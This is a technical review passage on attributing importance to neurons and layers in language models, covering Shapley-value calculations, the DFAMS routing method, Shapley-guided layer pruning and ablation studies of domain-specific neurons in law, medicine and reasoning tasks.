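$$\sum_{j\in\ell}\big|\,\mathbb{E}_x[\phi_j(x)]\,\big| \;\le\; \sum_{j\in\ell}\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|\phi_j(x)|\,\big]$$

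Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over examples. The left side measures consistent help or harm, while the right side also counts neurons that help on some examples and hurt on others. The attention-head scores of Michel, Levy and Neubig fall in between because they add up the signed products within a head, then take the absolute value for each example.

Averaging over tokens also dilutes brief effects. If a neuron matters only at the token "plaintiff" in a 100-token question, its average score is a hundredth of its score at that token. In a longer question, its average would be even lower.

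In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) combined scores over tokens to rank blocks of layers for removal. They replace each removed block with a simple linear map and, at every token, multiply the remaining error by the gradient of the loss. Adding up these signed products ranked the blocks inconsistently from one model to another. They instead square each product before adding, so errors at different tokens can't cancel.

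### A worked example

Suppose that neurons $a$ and $b$ are in layer 1, neuron $c$ is in layer 2, and the output is

$$f = \min(1, a+b)\cdot c$$

All three activations are 1, the baseline is zero, and ablating one neuron leaves the activations of the others unchanged. Neurons $a$ and $b$ back each other up, but the output also needs $c$. The neurons can join the model in six orders, and in each order one neuron raises the output from 0 to 1:

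| Order of joining | Neuron that raises the output |
|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | $c$ |
| $a, c, b$ | $c$ |
| $b, a, c$ | $c$ |
| $b, c, a$ | $c$ |
| $c, a, b$ | $a$ |
| $c, b, a$ | $b$ |

The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for $a$, 1/6 for $b$ and 2/3 for $c$. Adding them up by layer gives 1/3 for layer 1 and 2/3 for layer 2.

Now let the players be the two layers. The output is 1 only if both are present, so whichever joins second contributes 1. Each layer joins second in half of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. A layer's Shapley value therefore need not equal the sum of its neurons' Shapley values.

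The difference comes from how the Shapley value divides interactions. When every neuron is either fully on or fully off, the output is the same as

$$f = ac + bc - abc$$

The Shapley value divides each term equally among its neurons. Layer 1 gets half of $ac$, half of $bc$ and two thirds of $-abc$, for a total of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$. If the layers are the players instead, all three terms are interactions between the same two players. The terms add up to 1, so each layer gets half. The results differ because layer 1 supplies two of the three neurons in $abc$.

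The Shapley scores of a layer's neurons add up to the score the layer would get as a single unit if every interaction either stays within one layer or involves the same number of neurons from each layer it spans. This is always true when the output is quadratic, because each interaction then involves only two neurons. In that case, neuron scores from the second-order formula can be added up to give layer scores.

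Gradient × activation gives 0, 0 and 1 for the three neurons, so the layers score 0 and 1. The output is flat in $a$ and $b$ when both are active, as with the backup neurons earlier. The second-order formula gives the same scores because the Hessian is also zero there. But ablating all of layer 1 would reduce the output to zero.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
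| Shapley values of neurons, added up | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley values with layers as players | – | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Gradient × activation, added up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, one path for both layers | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Integrated gradients, a separate path for each layer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablating the whole layer | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |

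When integrated gradients uses a separate path for each layer, the summed neuron scores for a layer match the effect of ablating the whole layer, as completeness guarantees, apart from the error of using a finite number of steps. But a researcher who only wants to know the effect of removing a single layer can measure it directly with one extra run per layer, or 36 runs for Qwen3-8B. Adding up neuron scores makes more sense when the researcher also plans to pick neurons within the layer.

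### DFAMS: choosing layers and neurons to route queries

*DFAMS* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines neuron scores in this way to help decide which knowledge bases, if any, a language model should search for each query. The knowledge bases hold different kinds of documents, such as health records and research papers, and privacy rules may prevent anyone from merging them. The system decides using the activations of a small set of the model's neurons, selected as follows.

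1. They write a set of probing queries and label each with the correct knowledge base. A fixed prompt lists the knowledge bases and asks the model which one the query most likely belongs to, with "others" as an option. None of these queries appears in the training or test data.
2. They compute the loss on the correct label and use its gradient and Hessian to score every feed-forward neuron.
3. They average each neuron's score over the probing queries and add up the averages within each layer. The layers with the highest totals are selected, and the experiments use layers 26 and 27.
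4. Within each selected layer, they divide the neurons into groups of 20 adjacent ones and keep the 50 groups with the highest scores. This leaves 1,000 neurons per layer.
5. For a new query, they average the activations of these neurons over the tokens and join the two layers' results into a vector of 2,000 numbers.

A small network, trained on queries whose knowledge base is known, then maps this vector to a new space in which queries for the same knowledge base lie close together. Each knowledge base has several prototypes, or typical points, in that space. If a query is too far from all of them, the system does not search any knowledge base. Otherwise it divides ten document slots among the knowledge bases with the nearest prototypes.

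The scores measure how neurons affect the model's choice of a knowledge base, not its answer to the query. The probing set also mixes all the knowledge bases, so a high score doesn't link a neuron to any one of them. One of the three benchmarks, Med, has four knowledge bases that all cover medicine: PubMed, StatPearls, textbooks and medical Wikipedia pages. Choosing among them depends on the kind of source a query needs as well as the query's subject.

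Choosing layers by signed sum before choosing neurons could also discard useful neurons. In the table of four layers above, this would drop layer 1 first and never consider the neuron that scores 5. The groups of 20 are also a problem because the order of neurons within a feed-forward layer is arbitrary. Reordering the neurons along with their weights would not change the model's output, but it could change which groups score highest.

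### Checking the DFAMS formula

Yang and colleagues print the score as

$$\phi_j = -g_j^{(\gamma)}\theta_j - \tfrac12\,\omega_{jj}^{(j)}\theta_j^2H_{jj}^{(\gamma)} - \tfrac12\,\theta_j\sum_{k\neq j}\omega_{jk}^{(\mathcal S)}H_{jk}^{(\gamma)}\theta_k$$

As before, $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $H$ is its Hessian. The paper uses $\theta_j$ for both a neuron's activation and a model parameter, but the formula has the same form in either case. It describes the factors $\omega$ as weighting coefficients but doesn't give their values.

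For a quadratic loss, the earlier derivation gave the Shapley cost of removing part $j$ as

$$C_j = -g_j\theta_j + \tfrac12H_{jj}\theta_j^2 + \tfrac12\,\theta_j\sum_{k\neq j}H_{jk}\theta_k$$

The printed formula has the same terms, but if the weights $\omega$ all equal 1, both second-order terms have the opposite sign. The formula would be correct if the gradient came from a model with every part set to zero, because the calculation would then add parts instead of removing them, but the published algorithm computes gradients on the intact model.

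The output $f = ab$, with both activations equal to 1, shows how much the sign matters. If the loss is $-ab$, so that a larger output means a smaller loss, both gradients at the intact model are −1, and so is the Hessian entry that links $a$ and $b$. The derived formula gives each neuron its Shapley value of ½, as before. The printed formula gives each neuron $1 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac32$, for a total of 3 instead of the correct 1. The software may use negative weights, which would fix the error, or the second-order terms may be too small to affect the ranking, but the paper alone doesn't give enough information to tell.

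### Results and controls

With Qwen2.5-7B, DFAMS picked the right knowledge bases for 85.0% of queries on Wiki, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages divided into ten knowledge bases. RAGRoute, a rival system that trains a separate classifier for each knowledge base, did so for 76.1%. On Med, the figures were 71.8% and 69.0%. Better routing had a smaller effect on the final answers. DFAMS answered 78.9% of Wiki questions correctly, compared with 78.4% for RAGRoute, and 82.8% of Med questions, compared with 82.0% for the best rival.

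Yang and colleagues tested whether the choice of neurons matters by replacing the selected neurons with 2,000 random ones and, separately, with a full-layer vector of 3,584 numbers. They ran each comparison with and without the trained mapping network.

| Input to the router | Wiki, no training | Med, no training | Wiki, trained | Med, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 53.2% | 42.9% | 81.5% | 66.5% |
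| Full layer | 64.1% | 52.7% | 82.4% | 68.4% |
| Selected neurons | 67.7% | 54.7% | 85.0% | 71.8% |

The selected neurons were better in every column. Without training, their advantage over random neurons was 12 to 15 percentage points. With training, it fell to 3.5 points on Wiki and 5.3 on Med. The test sets contain 8,879 and 2,975 queries, so the choice of test questions can't explain gaps this large. However, the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between random draws or training runs.

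With randomly chosen neurons, DFAMS still beat RAGRoute by 5.4 points on Wiki, so most of its lead there doesn't depend on attribution. On Med, the random version scored 2.6 points below RAGRoute, and the neurons selected by attribution put DFAMS ahead. Training mattered more on Wiki, where leaving out the stage that separates the knowledge bases from one another lowered the score by 9.1 points.

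None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the Shapley-style score. The paper doesn't report whether the random neurons came from layers 26 and 27, so the advantage could come from choosing good layers, good neurons within them, or both. A stricter test would compare the selected neurons with random ones from the same two layers, and then with neurons selected from those layers by gradient × activation or by activation alone.

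A separate experiment tests the layer scores. On the third benchmark, a set of company policy documents, Yang and colleagues routed queries using one layer at a time:

| Layer | Activation | Gradient (millionths) | Shapley-style score | Routing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 7.53 | 0.671 | 0.377 | 72.7% |
| 27 | −10.19 | 1.030 | 1.190 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 3.13 | 0.662 | 0.136 | 56.6% |
| 3 | 3.89 | 0.615 | 0.134 | 46.2% |
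| 15 | 4.36 | 0.635 | 0.074 | 27.8% |

They conclude that the Shapley-style score tracks accuracy much better than the gradient does. The rank correlations with accuracy, calculated from these figures, are 0.9 for the score and 0.8 for the gradient, a difference of one swap in a ranking of only five layers. They cite layer 15 as having a high gradient and poor accuracy, but its gradient is the second lowest of the five. Depth could also explain much of the pattern, because the two best layers are near the end of the model.

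All of this evidence comes from decoding. Yang and colleagues didn't ablate the neurons to see whether the model itself became worse at choosing a knowledge base, so the experiments don't establish that the model depends on those neurons.

### Layers as players

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, score layers directly. They treat each attention and feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B as a player, and use accuracy on one of six question-answering tasks as the value function. They remove a block by skipping it, which leaves each token's vector unchanged.

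Llama 3 8B has 64 such blocks, too many to test every subset. Zhang and colleagues therefore remove only runs of neighboring blocks, at most four at a time, which takes about 250 combinations. They argue that this overestimates the Shapley values but keeps their order. The order isn't guaranteed, though. Suppose two distant blocks can each replace the other, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Short runs never include both, so each scores 0 and ranks below a block that contributes 0.1 on its own. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may introduce bias.

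They found that a few blocks near the start of each model mattered far more than the rest, and named them cornerstone layers. In Llama 3 8B, these are the first attention block and the first two feed-forward blocks. Averaged over tasks, the three highest-scoring blocks received between 29% and 38% of the total credit, depending on the model.

Whole-layer ablation, which doesn't depend on the sampling scheme, supports the finding. Removing one cornerstone layer lowered accuracy by an average of 29.3% in Llama 3 8B and 36.7% in Llama 3 70B, often to the level of random guessing. Removing any other layer lowered it by an average of 1.6% and 0.9%, respectively. Mixtral was more robust and usually stayed above chance, although removing a cornerstone layer still lowered its accuracy by 23.5% on average.

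Like neuron A from the first example, cornerstone layers aren't specific to any task, because every task depends on them. The second feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B received between 9% and 19% of the credit on each of the six tasks. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that these layers process the initial representation of the text, which all later layers build on.

A few blocks mattered much more for one task than for the others. In Zhang and colleagues' chart, the last attention block of Mixtral received 28.2% of the credit on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and no more than about 10% on any other task. This might reflect the format of the answers more than the content of the questions. Su and colleagues report that pruning changes how readily a model answers "yes", which can move BoolQ accuracy by 20 points or more independently of other tasks.

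DFAMS ranks late layers highest, whereas this method ranks early layers highest. The rankings are compatible because they come from different models and explain different outputs. An early layer can be essential to all processing without helping determine which knowledge base suits a query. The scoring method may also contribute to the difference, since a gradient-based score can be low for a layer whose removal would ruin the model.

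### Shapley-guided layer pruning

Later researchers used layer scores to decide what to prune. They mostly measured perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text. Because they computed it on general text, their scores reflect a layer's importance for language in general. A researcher could use legal text instead to measure each layer's importance for law.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, treat each transformer layer, including its attention and feed-forward blocks, as one player. Their value function is 1 divided by the perplexity. To score a layer, they try every combination of layers within a small window around it and leave the rest of the model intact. With a window of five, scoring the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B requires 512 combinations, compared with about 4.3 billion for exact Shapley values.

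One approach keeps every layer but removes fewer weights from those with high Shapley scores. When SparseGPT, an existing pruning method, removed 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 18.42 if every layer lost the same share, but only to 15.10 if the share depended on the layer's score. With Wanda, another pruning method, using the scores reduced perplexity from 70.84 to 34.95.

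Marini's bachelor's thesis, *Pruning-aware Shapley values estimation for Large Language Models nonuniform semistructured pruning* (2026), adapted this approach to a stricter form of pruning that removes two of every four neighboring weights. Each layer is either pruned this way or left alone. When she pruned Llama 2 7B by removing the smallest weights, sparing two of its 32 layers cut perplexity by about two thirds.

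Marini also compared two ways of treating a layer as absent. Sun and colleagues skip the layer entirely, although layers in the final model are only pruned. Pruning the layer instead gave scores that were consistently better at identifying the layers worth sparing. Scoring attention and feed-forward blocks separately brought no such gain, and it made the results worse when absent blocks were skipped.

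She also had to guess how Sun and colleagues weight the combinations within a window, because their paper doesn't specify it. The weight they print for the full Shapley formula is the reciprocal of the correct one. She tried two versions, and each worked better with a different definition of absence. In a model with 32 layers, one version puts 87.5% of the weight on the case where all four neighbors are present, which makes it almost the same as single-layer ablation. The other puts 87.5% on the case where all four are missing, so the two versions measure nearly opposite things, although both are called Shapley scores.

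*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* removes whole layers without using windows. It measures perplexity for a random sample of layer combinations, trains a small network to predict perplexity for other combinations, and estimates Shapley values from the predictions. With nine layers removed from Llama 3 8B, perplexity on the WikiText-2 test text was 45.3, compared with 63.8 for SLEB, a method that removes one layer at a time and remeasures the model after each removal. With 12 layers removed, SLEB had lower perplexity on the same text (126.9 compared with 304.5) but higher perplexity on two others.

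In another example from the paper, the best pair of layers to remove was 10 and 11, which gave a perplexity of 15.428. Layers 10 and 27 did the least damage individually, but removing both gave 15.454. The difference is small, but it shows that removing the layers with the lowest individual scores can miss the best combination. Shapley values have the same limit because they take interactions into account but reduce them to one number per layer. A ranking of those numbers can't show that layer 10 is better to remove with layer 11 than with layer 27.

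Su and colleagues measured how important such interactions are by removing layers in combination. They divided each of four models into 14 to 20 groups of up to two layers and evaluated all combinations of up to six removed groups, or up to four in the largest model, for a total of about 53,000 pruned models. They then compared the actual increase in loss with the sum of the increases from removing each group alone. In Qwen3-1.7B, the gap averaged 21% of the actual increase with two groups removed and 50% with six. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 7% to 25%.

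Each model had between three and five critical groups, usually the first ones, whose removal alone more than doubled perplexity. This agrees with the finding of cornerstone layers in other models. Among the remaining groups, removing two that were close together usually degraded performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra damage shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. These results support using a window, but a window of five reaches only two layers in each direction and would miss part of the effect.

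Ranking groups by the damage caused by removing each one alone tends to select neighboring groups, which is the wrong choice under these conditions. When four groups were removed this way, perplexity was 33% above the best possible value in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma-3-4B. SLEB, which measures the model again after every removal, found the best subset in 13 of 20 cases.

The best subset of layers to remove also depends on what replaces them. When Su and colleagues fitted a linear map to replace each run of removed layers, removing neighboring layers together worked better, because one map could compensate for the whole run. In Llama-3.1-8B with six groups removed, the subset that was best without replacement gave a perplexity of 84.2, which fell to 44.1 when the maps were added. Choosing the subset to work with the maps lowered it further, to 35.1.

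## Ablation experiments on law, medicine and reasoning

Four studies pick out neurons that appear to matter for a domain, ablate them and measure how much worse the model performs. Onami and colleagues compare law with medicine, arithmetic and other tasks. Han and colleagues compare language with three kinds of reasoning. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) looks for neurons relevant to individual exam questions. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) ablates neurons that are highly active on medical text.

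Ablation lowered performance on the chosen domain in all four studies. Whether the neurons are domain-specific depends on the comparisons in the last column.

| Study | Models | Ranking | Amount ablated | Replacement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onami and colleagues | Seven, with 4 to 20 billion parameters | Gradient × activation | 0.5% of units, including attention units | Zero | Random units; the other six tasks |
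| Han and colleagues | Six, with 24 to 123 billion parameters | Attribution patching | 0.1% of neurons | Activation on a near-copy of the input | Tasks from other domains |
| Chen and colleagues | Mainly Llama-2-7B | Integrated gradients, with a discount for common neurons | About 13 neurons per exam question | Zero, or double the normal value | Random neurons; highly active neurons; questions from other fields |
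| Tanwar and colleagues | Six, with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Mean activation | 1%, 5% or 100% of active neurons | Zero | None |

### Scores below chance

Onami and colleagues test three legal benchmarks: LexEval (Chinese law), LexGLUE (US law) and LEXam (Swiss law). Their other tasks are GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning, with two options per question) and WMT19 (translation). They suppressed the top 0.5% of units for each task by setting their activations to zero. The score on that task fell below 5% in 45 of the 49 combinations of model and task. These examples include some of the exceptions and oddities:

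| Model and task | Intact model | Top 0.5% suppressed | Random 0.5% suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, LexEval | 64.5% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 68.2% | 0.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, PIQA | 78.8% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, LEXam | 14.2% | 1.4% | 43.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, LEXam | 39.8% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIQA | 11.2% | 23.1% | 38.9% |

Lost knowledge alone can't explain the scores of zero. PIQA questions have two options, so a model that knew nothing about the physical world but still chose one would be right about half the time. To score zero, Qwen3-8B must either have chosen the wrong option every time, which would require the relevant knowledge, or have stopped giving answers that the scoring procedure could recognize. The second explanation is much more likely, though it is an inference from the scores, since Onami and colleagues don't report what the models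 wrote after suppression. If it is right, the suppressed units include some that the model needs to produce usable answers on any subject.

Some intact models had the same problem. Before any suppression, GPT-OSS-20B scored 11.2% on PIQA and Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.8%, both far below chance. For four of the 45 low scores after suppression, the intact model was already below 7%, so those four provide little evidence about the suppressed units.

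The results with random units also suggest that the scoring was unstable. Onami and colleagues describe performance after random suppression as "almost identical to the baseline", but it differed from the baseline by more than 10 points in 20 of the 49 combinations, and in 13 of those 20 it was higher. Qwen3-8B's LEXam score tripled, although suppressing 0.5% of its units can't have taught it Swiss law. The LEXam scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with a test set of 500 questions, and random variation with that many questions would be only about two points. A more likely explanation is that suppression changed the form of the answers, so that the scoring procedure recognized more of them.

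Ablating the top-scoring units still did far more damage than ablating random ones in most combinations. The experiment therefore supports the claim that gradient × activation finds influential units, but it doesn't show what those units do. Researchers could distinguish a loss of knowledge from a failure to produce a usable answer by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. This method always yields a choice, so a model that had lost only its knowledge would score at about chance.

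The effect also depends on how many units are suppressed. In Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to fall when between 10 and 100 units were suppressed, out of more than a million. In the two Qwen3 models, it fell sharply between 100 and 1,000. Suppressing the top 1% ruined performance on nearly every task. For the top 0.3%, Onami and colleagues name only seven combinations of model and task in which the damage stayed within the intended task. They chose 0.5% because task-specific units were clearest at that level. If they judged this from the test results, the choice favored finding task-specific units.

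### Units shared by all seven tasks

Onami and colleagues also suppressed each task's top 0.5% of units and tested the model on the other six tasks. In Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, this mainly harmed the task whose units were suppressed. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, suppressing any task's units ruined performance on nearly every task. Suppressing most tasks' units had the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, but suppressing GSM8K's units harmed only GSM8K.

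They then counted the units that appear on all seven lists.

| Model | Units per list | Shared by all seven tasks | Share of each list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 5.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 36.9% |

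If the lists were independent, we would expect them to share practically no units in any model. GPT-OSS-20B may not be comparable with the other models. A list of 1,305 units implies that Onami and colleagues scored only about 261,000 units, compared with 1.1 million in the much smaller Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, and the low total suggests that they left out many of the neurons inside its experts.

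After the researchers removed the shared units from every list, suppressing the remaining units harmed mainly the intended task in all seven models. They conclude that every model contains task-specific neurons. In Qwen3-8B, sparing 316 units, or 0.03% of those scored, was enough to protect the other tasks.

However, a unit can be on all seven lists without being necessary for every task. Gemma-3-12B has 1,310 units on all seven lists, so suppressing any one list suppresses all of them. The model could still do most of the other tasks, even though these units had also scored in the top 0.5% for those tasks. Their high scores therefore didn't predict damage, perhaps because other units can replace them. Suppressing only the shared units would show how much each task depends on them, but Onami and colleagues don't report this test.

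The evidence for law-specific neurons is weaker than for benchmark-specific ones. If suppressing the neurons on the LexEval list harms performance on LexEval but not on LexGLUE or LEXam, those neurons are specific to one set of Chinese questions rather than to legal reasoning. However, Onami and colleagues find relatively high overlap among the three legal lists in five of the models. In Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, they also find a weak tendency for one legal task's neurons to affect the other two tasks.

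Some of this overlap may come from the question format. In four models, the legal lists also overlap substantially with those for MedQA and PIQA, and all five tasks are multiple-choice. GSM8K requires a worked solution, which could explain why suppressing the neurons on its list didn't hurt performance on the other tasks in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. This explanation fits GPT-OSS-20B less well, because its legal lists overlap with those for both GSM8K and MedQA.

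### Discounting common neurons

Chen and colleagues' method, Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution (QRNCA), reduces a neuron's score according to how many questions the neuron matters for. They test it on 552 multiple-choice questions from six high-school subjects and on a second set of 600 questions in six languages.

1. Write each question in three prompt templates, shuffle the answer options and ask the model to reply with only a letter.
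2. Score every feed-forward neuron with integrated gradients, using the probability of the correct letter as the output. Llama-2-7B has gated neurons, and the method scores only one of the two factors in each activation.
3. For each question, put the neurons that score more than 20% of the maximum into a cluster.
4. Multiply each neuron's score by the factor below, which is smaller for neurons that appear in many clusters.
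5. Keep the 20 neurons with the highest adjusted scores, then delete any that appear in more than 30% of all clusters.

The factor for neuron $j$ is

$$\log\frac{|C|}{|C_j|+1}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of clusters and $|C_j|$ is the number that contain neuron $j$. With 500 clusters, a neuron that appears in four of them has its score multiplied by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. A neuron that appears in 99 has its score multiplied by $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. Search engines use a similar formula to give less weight to common words.

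To test the selected neurons, Chen and colleagues set them to zero and measured the average change in the probability of the correct answer. They did this for the question that the neurons came from and for random questions from unrelated fields. The results for the school subjects were:

| Neurons set to zero | Change on the original question | Change on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.1% | +0.1% |
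| Most active | −45.4% | −45.1% |
| Integrated gradients, adapted from an earlier method | −85.7% | −85.3% |
| QRNCA without the factor in step 4 | −82.8% | −74.1% |
| QRNCA without deleting common neurons | −59.3% | −33.6% |
| Full QRNCA | −27.7% | −5.0% |

Ablating the neurons with the highest unadjusted scores damaged performance in the target domain the most, but it damaged performance on unrelated questions almost as much. The discount and the deletion made the damage much more specific to the domain, but also much smaller. A test that compared the selected neurons only with random ones would have favored the least specific method in the table.

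Chen and colleagues also found that the common neurons promote option letters such as "B", punctuation and frequent words such as "and". This supports the suspicion that some of the top-scoring units in Onami and colleagues' lists help to produce an answer letter and have little to do with law or medicine. However, this is an inference, because the two studies use different models and formulas.

Because the unrelated questions always come from other fields, the test cannot distinguish a neuron that affects all of biology from one that affects a single biology question. Chen and colleagues did pool the neurons of each subject and measure how much the pools overlap. Related subjects, such as geography and biology, share more neurons, and subjects overlap more with each other than languages do.

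### Selecting medical neurons by activation

Tanwar and colleagues ran each of their models on 100 million tokens of medical research articles and recorded the activations of the feed-forward neurons. For the ablation experiment, they used the base, instruction-tuned and medical versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They set the neurons with the highest mean activations to zero and tested the models on 16 sets of medical tasks, including answering exam questions and writing clinical notes.

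| Active neurons set to zero | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 20% |
| Top 5% | 62.6% |
| All | 93% |

These losses are relative to each model's original score. With the average loss, a model that began at 75% accuracy would fall to 60% after the first ablation and to 28% after the second, which is barely above the 25% expected from guessing on a test with four options.

Tanwar and colleagues didn't ablate random neurons or test non-medical tasks for comparison, so their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that a small subset of neurons carries important medical information. Neurons that are highly active on medical articles may be highly active on any English text, and damaging them could harm every ability the model has. When Chen and colleagues set the most active neurons to zero, the damage was the same on related and unrelated questions. If Tanwar and colleagues'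 neurons behave the same way, ablating the top 1% would also lower performance on law or history by about 20%.

Their other results give little reason to think that the neurons are specifically medical. They expected a larger proportion of neurons to be active in the medical models than in the general ones on medical text, but the proportions were similar at each layer. The medical versions withstood the 1% ablation better than the base models, but so did the general instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that the extra robustness didn't come from medical training.

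Removing the top 1% by activation also did much less harm than removing the top 1% by gradient × activation did in Onami and colleagues' experiments, where it ruined performance on nearly every task. We would expect this if many highly active neurons have little effect on the output. The comparison is only suggestive, since Onami and colleagues also removed attention units and used different models and tests.

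### Minimal pairs in four domains

Han and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether neurons are specific to a whole domain. It covers 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are nearly identical items with different correct answers. In one social reasoning pair, changing "Ali just won the competition" to "Ali just lost the competition" changes the correct answer about how Ali feels from joyful to sad.

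The two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens. Han and colleagues kept only pairs where the model answered both prompts correctly, and they excluded a task for any model that did so on fewer than 60% of the task's pairs. They then used attribution patching at the last prompt token, summed each neuron's scores over the pairs and selected the top 0.1% of neurons. This gave between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

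Minimal pairs remove much of the effect of format, because a neuron that does the same thing on both prompts scores close to zero. With a zero baseline, as in Onami and colleagues' experiment, a neuron that helps produce an answer in the right format could score very high on every task.

Han and colleagues measure the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the lists are equally long, two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of each list, and two tasks in different domains share about 6%. Two random lists would have an overlap of 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

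The minimal pairs probably explain part of the large difference from Onami and colleagues' results. In Llama-3.1-8B, 37% of each list appeared on all seven lists, a much stricter condition than appearing on two. The shorter lists also contributed. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% instead of 0.1%, average overlap across domains rose to 10.2%, and the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap fell from 4.3 to 1.4. But the low cross-domain overlap doesn't show that the domains use separate neurons for everything, because minimal pairs leave out neurons that may well be shared.

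### Ablation across domains

Han and colleagues tested the neurons by selecting them on one task and ablating them on another. They ran the model on the second task's original prompt, but replaced each selected neuron's activation with its activation on the near-copy. If the two tasks depend on the same neurons, this should push the model toward the near-copy's answer, which is wrong for the original.

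Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. These figures exclude cases where a task's own neurons were ablated. Accuracy depends on which of two continuations the model makes more probable, so the model always gives a usable answer. This avoids the main problem with Onami and colleagues' scores.

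| Domain | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains | Loss when other domains' neurons are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The last two columns correspond to the two requirements for specificity described earlier. Language and formal reasoning clearly meet both. The differences for social reasoning are in the same direction but aren't statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15), so the evidence for neurons specific to social reasoning is weak.

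Formal reasoning also dominates the average loss of 25.9 points, because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight would reduce the average loss to 19.1 points, still about eight times the loss across domains.

Much of the damage depends on the swapped-in activations. Han and colleagues repeated the ablation in Qwen2.5-32B with zeros and means, and found the same pattern but much smaller losses within each domain:

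| Domain | Near-copy activations | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Han and colleagues point out that activations from the near-copy push the model toward wrong answers, whereas replacing activations with zero or a mean mostly removes information. The larger losses therefore measure how easily these neurons can change an answer. The smaller losses better indicate how well the model works without these neurons, and they show that it keeps most of its ability in every domain.

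Ablating more neurons causes more damage, but the damage is less specific to the domain. In the same model, ablating the top 5% with near-copy activations lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. At 0.1%, the drops were 18.3 and 2.0 points. Han and colleagues also set the top 5% to zero and asked the model how heat-aging affects a rubber band. This is their only example of open-ended text, so it can't show how often the result occurs. The model made grammatical errors but reached the right physical conclusions without its language neurons, while it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong without its physical-reasoning neurons.

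### Whether the domains reflect the prompts

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so their neurons could overlap because of the wording rather than the reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-small, which can do their language tasks but not their reasoning tasks. It answered both prompts correctly in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the three reasoning domains. Those reasoning scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same continuation for both prompts.

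If the datasets alone created the grouping, it should also appear in GPT-2. GPT-2's lists of neurons did overlap more within domains than across them, but mostly because of the language tasks. When Han and colleagues left out those tasks, the within-domain overlap was only 1.6 times the cross-domain overlap, and the difference was barely significant. They call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in the large models, but the gap in their standardized effect sizes is smaller, with 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for each large model.

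The GPT-2 result makes it unlikely that the method finds these domains in every model. It is less informative about why the large models differ from GPT-2, because they have hundreds of times as many parameters and were trained differently. A model similar in size to the large ones that failed only the social tasks, for example, would be a better comparison.

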